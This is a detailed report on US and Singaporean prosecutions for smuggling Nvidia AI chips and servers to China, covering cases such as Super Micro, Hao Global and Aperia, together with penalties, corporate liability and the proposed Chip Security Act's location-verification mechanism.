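The amount in the first row is a maximum. BIS closes most self-disclosures with a warning letter or no action, and it might do the same for a distributor that made a first mistake and has since updated its chart.

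In the cases in the last two rows, the managers also risk prison. If the distributor made a $400,000 profit on the sale, twice its gain would be $800,000, so the $1 million limit on the criminal fine for an ECRA violation would still apply. If the gain were $2 million, the limit would be $4 million.

If the shipment had been a single spare part worth $50,000, twice its value would be only $100,000, so the legal maximum would be the fixed sum of $374,474. But the base penalty in a case that was not egregious would not exceed $50,000.

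### ALX Solutions: payments from the wrong companies

ALX Solutions was a computer parts seller in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Its website offered high-powered processors to individuals and businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County residents illegally exported 'sensitive' high-power AI microchips to China* (2025). An order for AI chips would therefore not have looked unusual.

In August 2025 federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, who ran the company. They were charged with violating ECRA by exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The chips included H100s, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

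The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025) refers to at least 21 shipments, all to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The December 2024 shipment allegedly carried a false label and contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. ALX had not applied for a licence.

Investigators found no payments from the companies named as buyers in the paperwork. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, one of which paid $1 million in January 2024. Agents also say they found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade the rules. Such messages can be evidence of wilfulness, which shipping records alone may not prove.

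ALX was founded shortly after the first AI chip controls took effect. BIS published its warning about customers with no earlier purchases only in May 2025, when the alleged scheme was almost over. But a freight forwarder named as the final recipient was already a warning sign under the older guidance.

A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiracy over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). In June, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for a similar conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The court district, the offence and the sum fit the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang.

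That is a small fraction of the 20 years the original charge carried. The extra day helps the prisoner, because federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences of more than a year.

### Janford Realtor: an estate agency that bought AI chips

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa that had never handled a property sale. The third, Brian Raymond, owned an electronics company in Alabama that allegedly supplied chips to the group. The fourth, Jing Chen, was in the United States on a student visa.

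The indictment describes four exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two took 400 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing Nvidia H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips, a successor to the H100. The Justice Department gives no total value for the hardware but says the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

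The alleged false statement was about where the chips were going. Prosecutors say the defendants knew they needed licences, never applied for any, and used false paperwork and invented contracts to hide the destination.

All four face charges of conspiracy to violate ECRA, ECRA violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face money-laundering counts. The maximum terms for Ho's 18 counts add up to more than 300 years, but judges seldom impose maximum terms one after another. The government also wants to keep the 50 H200s. The charges are still allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

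Raymond's position is the most relevant to distributors. A sale from Alabama to Florida is not an export, so it needs no export licence. A domestic seller can still be guilty if it knowingly helps the buyer export the goods illegally. A seller that does not know has no such liability, but a supplier that asked what business Janford was in would have had a red flag to resolve, because an estate agency ordering AI chips is as odd as the bakery ordering lasers in BIS's guidance.

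### Operation Gatekeeper and Hao Global: a false end user

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying AI chips while supposedly operating from an office suite that was vacant, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. By May 2025, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

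The supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court records. The first order was for 60 boards of H100s at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The boards went from North Carolina to New York and then to Singapore and Hong Kong, and the shipping papers described them as computer servers.

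Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user for the second order, which was worth $55.6 million. The money came from a Hong Kong logistics company. BIS agents stopped the first consignment of 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025.

Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods must stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. In a criminal case, such a form is evidence that the buyer knew the law, which makes wilfulness much easier to prove, though distributors sometimes treat it as a formality.

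Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. The company faced probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

Prosecutors charged two more men in connection with the scheme:

- **Fanyue Gong**, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The export papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts. Gong faces a charge of conspiring to smuggle goods, with a maximum of 10 years.
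- **Benlin Yuan**, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, allegedly organised inspectors for the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Yuan faces a charge of conspiring to violate ECRA, with a maximum of 20 years.

The inspection took place because BIS had quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse and the group thought thieves had them. Someone linked to the Hong Kong company offered an undercover agent $1 million to return the chips. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

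On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia would be allowed to sell H200s to China. His statement does not excuse the earlier shipments, because whether an exporter needed a licence depends on the law at the time of export.

**Should Lenovo have noticed?**

The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part. The company told The Wire China that the sale was a standard domestic one to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have done more to check.

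Lenovo asked who the end user was, as BIS recommends, and Hsu lied. But the buyer had been inactive for ten years and had an empty office, yet was about to spend more than $10 million on AI hardware. A visit to the address or a call to the supposed end user might have exposed the lie, though US law did not specifically require either for a domestic sale. It is hard to say whether the missing history was a red flag in October 2024, seven months before BIS added it to its published list.

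### An order that a compliance review stopped

In another case, the seller's checks worked. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, supposedly for a business in Thailand. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. English signed certifications that the servers were not going to China, and by January 2024 he had paid more than $20 million, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026).

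During the compliance review, concerns arose about the Chinese ties of another participant, Stanley Yi Zheng. The chip manufacturer could not verify a real end user in Thailand, and the order did not go ahead. English tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that sale also failed.

Prosecutors nevertheless charged English, Zheng and a third man, Matthew Kelly, with conspiracy in March 2026. Their evidence includes messages, quoted from court records by Fortune (2026), in which Zheng asked Kelly to delete references to China. When Kelly replied that others had already seen them, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

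### The charges against Earthmade Computer

On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, California. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes servers worth more than $300 million, nearly twice the value of the hardware in Operation Gatekeeper. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

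Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) gives the example of 27 H100 servers, which Earthmade bought for about $7.6 million and shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

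When Lui allegedly made these sales, servers like these could be shipped to Malaysia or Singapore without a US licence, so an exporter could avoid applying to BIS by giving a false destination. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter trying this now would have to lie in a licence application or ship without a licence. Either would be a violation even before the servers were sent on to another country.

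### Why detection matters more than the maximum penalty

A 20-year maximum sentence does little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught. Investigators found the New Jersey warehouse after a tip about the chips, and Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant had nothing to gain. A bill in Congress would let BIS pay people who report violations, possibly with a share of the penalty. BIS has lost many staff since early 2025, according to the same article.

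Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, thinks some smuggling will always continue because stopping all of it would cost too much. Heim argues for asking more of sellers. This is cost-effective for the government because a distributor's compliance officer sees the order months before an investigator does, but it also moves much of the cost to companies that have done nothing wrong.

Besides small traders, prosecutors have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who was indicted with Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) sees the indictment as a sign that criminal liability is reaching corporate leaders. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

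### What violations have cost large companies

Two settlements over other products show what breaking the EAR can cost a large technology company.

The hard drive maker Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay BIS $300 million for selling more than 7 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Seagate made the drives outside the United States and had concluded that the foreign direct product rule did not cover them. BIS disagreed because the factories used US-controlled equipment. A server maker in Taiwan or Malaysia could make the same mistake.

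The penalty was about 27% of the sales, well below the legal maximum of twice their value. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate could keep trading as long as it paid the instalments and followed the settlement terms, which included audits of its export compliance.

Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design tools, also pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to break export controls. It had supplied a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and bought under another name. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the customer's identity from compliance staff, but the parent company was still held responsible. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties and accepted three years of probation.

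## The Super Micro case: a server maker's staff, a Southeast Asian buyer and a failed inspection

Prosecutors in New York allege that a co-founder, a manager and a contractor at Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, helped a company in Southeast Asia buy controlled servers for customers in China. They say the buyer then passed off replicas as the real machines. The alleged deception is similar to the one at Cadence, where employees hid a customer's identity from their own compliance staff, but involves far larger sums.

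### What the indictment alleges

Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies the defendants:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, who sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development;
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager who ran the Taiwan office;
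- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Each faces charges of conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The ECRA charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody had a licence to send them there.

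As in the Earthmade case, naming an end user in Southeast Asia allegedly let the group avoid applying for a licence.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is the amount they trace to China most precisely, and they do not say that all the servers went there. At $280,000 each, $510 million would buy about 1,800 H100 servers.

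The indictment does not name Company-1. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies it as a company in Thailand and the recipient as the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving the hardware.

### Why the checks did not stop the shipments

When Super Micro asked who the end user was, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records naming Company-1. Liaw and Chang worked for Super Micro, so they were well placed to know what would satisfy its compliance team.

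As the orders grew, the compliance team became concerned, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang is also accused of managing access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

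BIS recommends this kind of evidence about the site. But a lease that reaches the compliance team through the sales office is only as reliable as the sales office. The compliance team could have contacted the landlord or the data centre directly.

**The company's audits**

For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China. According to the Californian broadcaster KION, the indictment also describes an auditor who was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, while Sun provided photos and videos of the replicas. Pictures supplied by the company under audit do not independently confirm the buyer's claims.

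A warehouse full of AI servers should have prompted questions even without a close look. The hardware is expensive and soon outdated, so a genuine buyer would normally install it quickly.

An earlier review had also found nothing. After the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024, the board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, to investigate. She reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew of possible diversion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. The alleged scheme was already under way, but the review covered only transactions that EY had picked out, so it could reveal little about the rest of the company's exports.

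**The government's inspection**

In December 2025, the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases in a "post-shipment verification", in which an official visits the buyer to check that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas with labels and serial numbers. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported by The Indian Express.

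It is unclear whether the replicas fooled the officer. In a letter published by Supermicro (2026), Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as the company's compliance team. The Justice Department describes only an attempt to pass the inspection, and it brought charges three months later.

The visit took place about seven months after the spring 2025 shipments, so it could reveal a diversion but not prevent one. The brokers also had time to prepare. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels cannot tell a good replica from a server. Switching on a random sample and reading the serial numbers electronically would have exposed machines that did not work.

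Inspectors can also collect evidence from the seller before they visit the buyer. In the inquiry into the Singaporean company Megaspeed, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records before BIS agents and local police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive (The Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026).

In the order for 750 servers that failed in early 2024, the seller told Tommy Shad English it was "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was copied into the emails, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The chip manufacturer also checked the end user, and did not depend on the seller's sales staff for its information. Super Micro's compliance team, by contrast, allegedly had to work around a board member. A server maker can reduce that risk by letting only the compliance team lift a hold, and by having the team report to independent directors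 when an executive is pressing for the sale.

### One guilty plea and a trial in March 2027

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three announced in March.

The plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether Sun will cooperate. The court has set sentencing for 8 September 2027, after the scheduled start of Liaw's trial. That timing would suit an agreement to testify but does not prove that one exists.

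Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Chang, whom the Justice Department called a fugitive in March, had not appeared in the case when Sun pleaded guilty, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty.

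### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

Under US federal law, a company can commit a crime through its staff. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about a railway that had paid illegal rebates. Courts generally ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. If so, the employee's acts and knowledge normally count as the company's, even if the employee broke company policy. The same can apply to a contractor who acts as the company's agent.

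Suppose a distributor's sales manager learns that servers ordered by a Malaysian company are really for a user in Beijing, and hides this from the compliance officer.

| What the manager does | Does the manager's knowledge count as the distributor's? |
|---|---|
| Books the sale as usual, and the distributor earns the revenue | Generally yes, even though the compliance officer knew nothing |
| Takes a bribe from the buyer, but also wants to meet the distributor's sales target | Usually yes, because a mixed motive is enough |
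| Steals the servers and sells them privately | Usually not, because the manager is acting against the distributor |

The allegations against Liaw and Chang look most like the first row. Selling servers was part of their work, the money went to Super Micro, and the US Attorney in Manhattan said the aim was "to drive sales and generate revenues". If prosecutors prove this, they could probably attribute the two men's knowledge to the company. Sun's position is less certain because it depends on how far Sun acted for Super Micro rather than for the brokers or the buyer.

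Whether a board member's knowledge counts as Super Micro's own could matter in a civil case too, despite strict liability. The company's paperwork gave Southeast Asia as the destination, so its defence would be that it had no reason to think otherwise. Attributing the board member's knowledge to the company would make that defence much weaker.

### Why prosecutors have not charged Super Micro

Prosecutors have not said why they did not charge the company, and the law does not require them to charge every company they could. Under Justice Department policy, they should consider, among other things, how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, the company's record, its compliance programme, its cooperation and whether prosecuting the individuals is enough.

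In Super Micro's favour, the Justice Department describes its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company says it put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun when the indictment became public, and that it is cooperating with the authorities. However, one of the accused sat on its board, and the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran.

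Trade lawyers writing on Mondaq find the outcome unusual, because export investigations of multinationals more often end in a settlement with the company and no executive in custody. They think a company that has a robust compliance programme and cooperates can hope for similar treatment.

That may be premature. In June 2026, it emerged that the company had received a grand jury subpoena from the same US Attorney's office for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that the allegations pointed to "serious compliance failures". Prosecutors could still charge the company, or show it leniency for its cooperation.

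Singapore has separately brought fraud charges over servers bought by a company called Aperia. In November 2026, it complained of "limited cooperation" from Super Micro in the Singapore investigation. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with all of Singapore's requests, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

### What the company's own review found

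Two independent directors led an internal investigation, with a law firm and forensic accountants. They examined the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" who had bought restricted products. The company published the results on 20 August 2026.

According to Supermicro (2026), the investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme. They did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations, and they found no reason to doubt its published accounts. The company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith.

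These findings do not contradict the indictment. "Current" management does not include Liaw, who had left by then, and a sale to Company-1 would not be a direct sale to China, even if every server ended up there.

The company also disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say how many staff were involved or what they had done. The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations for the compliance programme but did not publish them. Other server makers can therefore learn little from the review about which controls had failed.

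### Claims by shareholders and possible action by BIS

Super Micro's share price fell 33.3% the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment. Five days later, an investor, Apurva Bhuva, sued the company, Liang and the chief financial officer, David Weigand. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) covers people who bought the company's securities between 30 April 2024 and 19 March 2026.

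The complaint alleges that the company failed to tell investors that a significant share of its server sales went to companies based in China, that these sales broke export law and that its export controls had material weaknesses. The company's annual report warned that breaking export rules could lead to penalties, but Bhuva's lawyers argue that this presented violations as a possibility when they were already happening. To win on the main claim, they must show that the defendants misled investors knowingly or recklessly, so the dispute over who knew what will matter here too.

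The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has also subpoenaed documents about the company's customers, including the one in the indictment.

BIS has announced no penalty against Super Micro. BIS generally has until May 2030 to bring a case over the May 2025 shipments. If it could hold the company liable for the whole $510 million, the maximum penalty would be twice that, or $1.02 billion. Seagate's case suggests that a settlement would be much lower.

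### Chips that report their location

Because people can forge labels and leases, some members of Congress want a more reliable way to locate chips. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month as the Super Micro indictment.

**What the bill would require**

The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips and products sent abroad, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the product. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, according to the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

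Chip manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Manufacturers would probably do most of the technical work, but the requirement also covers reexports and in-country transfers, so a distributor in Singapore would have to make sure the servers it passes on have an approved mechanism.

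The Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections and company statements are the kinds of check that allegedly failed at Super Micro, so the law might change little if the department required only those.

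**How a location signal works**

In one design, a computer at a known location (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300 × 10 ÷ 2). It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

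A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a busy network can also cause a delay. A chip that never replies may be in China, in a box, or on a network that blocks the signal, so the seller would have to investigate.

An empty replica could not have produced a signature. Regular signals could also have raised an alarm within days of the alleged shipments in spring 2025, months before the August audit. They would not help when a company from a restricted country rents chips over a network, because the chips stay in a permitted location.

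**Objections to the bill**

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

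Nvidia itself has since weakened the argument. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. Tracking is therefore feasible, at least for customers who install the software. It is less clear how well the software would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

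There are also objections about security, privacy and cost:

- **Security.** Any function that answers outside requests gives attackers something to target, and a stolen key could let another device impersonate the chip. A system that only answers location requests is less dangerous than one that can also switch the chip off.
- **Privacy.** A data centre may not want a US company or government to know where its machines are and when they are running. The timing method reveals only a maximum distance, which is less intrusive than exact coordinates.
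- **Cost.** Someone has to run the landmarks, maintain the software and follow up each missing reply. Small distributors would find the last task hardest, because they often have no staff near the data centre. Inspections need no new technology but require many more inspectors.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer could prepare. The alleged preparations for the December 2025 inspection support this criticism.

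**Status in December 2026**

The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. People who spoke to Eastland said he was the last lawmaker whose approval its supporters needed, and that the text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has yet to pass this one. If the measure becomes law in December with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

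## Singapore: fraud charges over false statements about the end user

US prosecutors in the Super Micro case are relying on US export law, but prosecutors in Singapore have brought fraud charges over servers that may have contained controlled chips. They have charged three executives of the Aperia Group with defrauding the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for breaking US export law. Singapore also has an export control law, but it only partly covers AI servers.

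### What the Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires

The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) requires a company to get a permit to export "strategic goods". The government lists these goods, which are either military or "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The current list has applied since 1 December 2025. It follows the European Union's 2024 dual-use list, which combines the controls of four international regimes (Singapore Customs, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2025).

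The US limits for AI chips in ECCN 3A090 are not among those international controls. A server may still fall under another entry on Singapore's list, such as the one for high-performance computers, which uses a different measure of speed from TPP. A distributor in Singapore therefore has to classify each server under both the US list and Singapore's.

If the server is listed, the distributor must apply for a permit at least five working days before loading. Some goods that only pass through Singapore are exempt if they leave the free trade zone quickly enough, but the exemption does not apply to a Singapore company that buys servers and then ships them to Malaysia, because that is an export.

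The Act also has a catch-all control for goods that are not on the list. A company needs a permit if Customs has told it that the goods are probably for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them, or if it knows this or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. A company accused of having reasonable grounds for suspicion has a defence if it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied from them that the goods were for something else. The catch-all does not cover training a commercial AI model in China or conventional military use.

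For a first offence of exporting without a permit, the maximum is two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. (S$ means Singapore dollars, worth about $0.78 each.) If the servers were worth S$10 million, the fine could reach S$30 million.

**Import certificates**

Singapore law directly supports foreign export controls in one situation, where an importer chooses to apply for an import certificate for goods that are export-controlled in the country they come from. Under the *Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995), the importer must name the end user and may not re-export the goods without written approval from Customs. These duties apply only if someone has obtained a certificate.

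### The government's position on US export controls

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, which are those that no international body has agreed. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. But the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around such controls, he said, and would investigate deceptive practices, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

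The trade ministry and Singapore Customs repeated this in a joint advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). They encourage companies to carry out KYC checks, screen end users and look for red flags such as abnormal shipping routes. These checks are recommendations, like BIS's checks of May 2025.

A company that openly ships an unlisted server from Singapore in breach of US law may have committed no offence in Singapore. But if it lied to obtain the server, prosecutors there can charge it with fraud.

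### The fraud offence

Section 424B of the Penal Code has applied since 28 July 2023, as Rajah & Tann Asia (2023) note, about four months before the first alleged false statement in the Aperia case. It deals with fraud connected with contracts for goods or services. A person commits the offence by fraudulently or dishonestly:

- making a false representation;
- failing to disclose information that the person has a legal duty to disclose; or
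- abusing a position of trust over someone else's financial interests.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the lie deceived anyone, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code*. The false statement does not have to be material either, as the text in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* shows. A buyer could therefore be guilty even if the supplier doubted the form or would have sold the servers anyway. Genuine business mistakes and ordinary contract disputes are not crimes under section 424B.

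### The tip and the first charges

The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. In March 2025, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip had not come from a foreign government (HeadTopics, *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*). He also said it was unclear whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination (The Standard, *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*).

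On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day:

- **Alan Wei** and **Aaron Woon**, the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, allegedly conspired to defraud a supplier.
- **Li Ming** allegedly made false statements to a supplier about a different company, Luxuriate Your Life.

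In these early charges, Wei and Woon allegedly promised that the servers would not go to anyone other than the authorised end user, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). Li allegedly named Luxuriate Your Life as the end user.

On 2 April 2026, Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, became the fourth person charged in the case. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy with Wei and Woon to tell Dell that Aperia International would be the end user "when this was not the case".

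### Charges against companies and for money laundering

In July 2026, prosecutors widened the case to three suppliers and charged companies for the first time. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly falsely represented to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the Aperia Group companies would be the end user of the servers. The group consists of Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Prosecutors also charged these companies because Wei, Woon and Lim were key officers.

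Prosecutors later made the allegation against Li more specific. They say that in November 2023 Li twice told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. They also say Li falsely claimed to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, but in fact controlled it.

The money-laundering charges concern the Aperia executives' handling of the alleged proceeds. Wei allegedly used about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million. About S$3.2 million more allegedly went into Wei's bank accounts, and Woon and Lim each allegedly received about S$1 million.

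The police have barred anyone from selling the house and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Together these assets are worth about $43 million.

Wei and the three Aperia companies deny wrongdoing. Their lawyers said in July that they would contest all the charges and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The lawyers pointed out that the deals involved suppliers and customers in several countries, each with its own rules.

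The US rules changed during the period, but this seems a limited defence to a fraud charge, because whether Aperia was the end user is a question of fact that does not depend on which chips needed a US licence at the time. The changes could matter more to whether the defendants were dishonest, if they can show that they misunderstood a question on a form.

### The fifth defendant and the 917 servers

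In November 2026, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Shi faces one charge for each transaction.

Shi is charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies, as CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports, and is not accused of lying to the server makers. Prosecutors say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. The court set bail at S$300,000 with electronic monitoring, and the next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

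The servers were worth more than $100 million, or roughly $109,000 each. That is well below the roughly $280,000 cost of an H100 server, so many of them may have held fewer or weaker chips. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. This uncertainty matters less for the fraud charges than it would in an export control case.

The table shows the charges against all five people and six companies.

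| Defendant | Charges |
|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 of fraud |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 of helping others to commit offences involving a bank account and a director's duties |
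| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of consenting to money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering |

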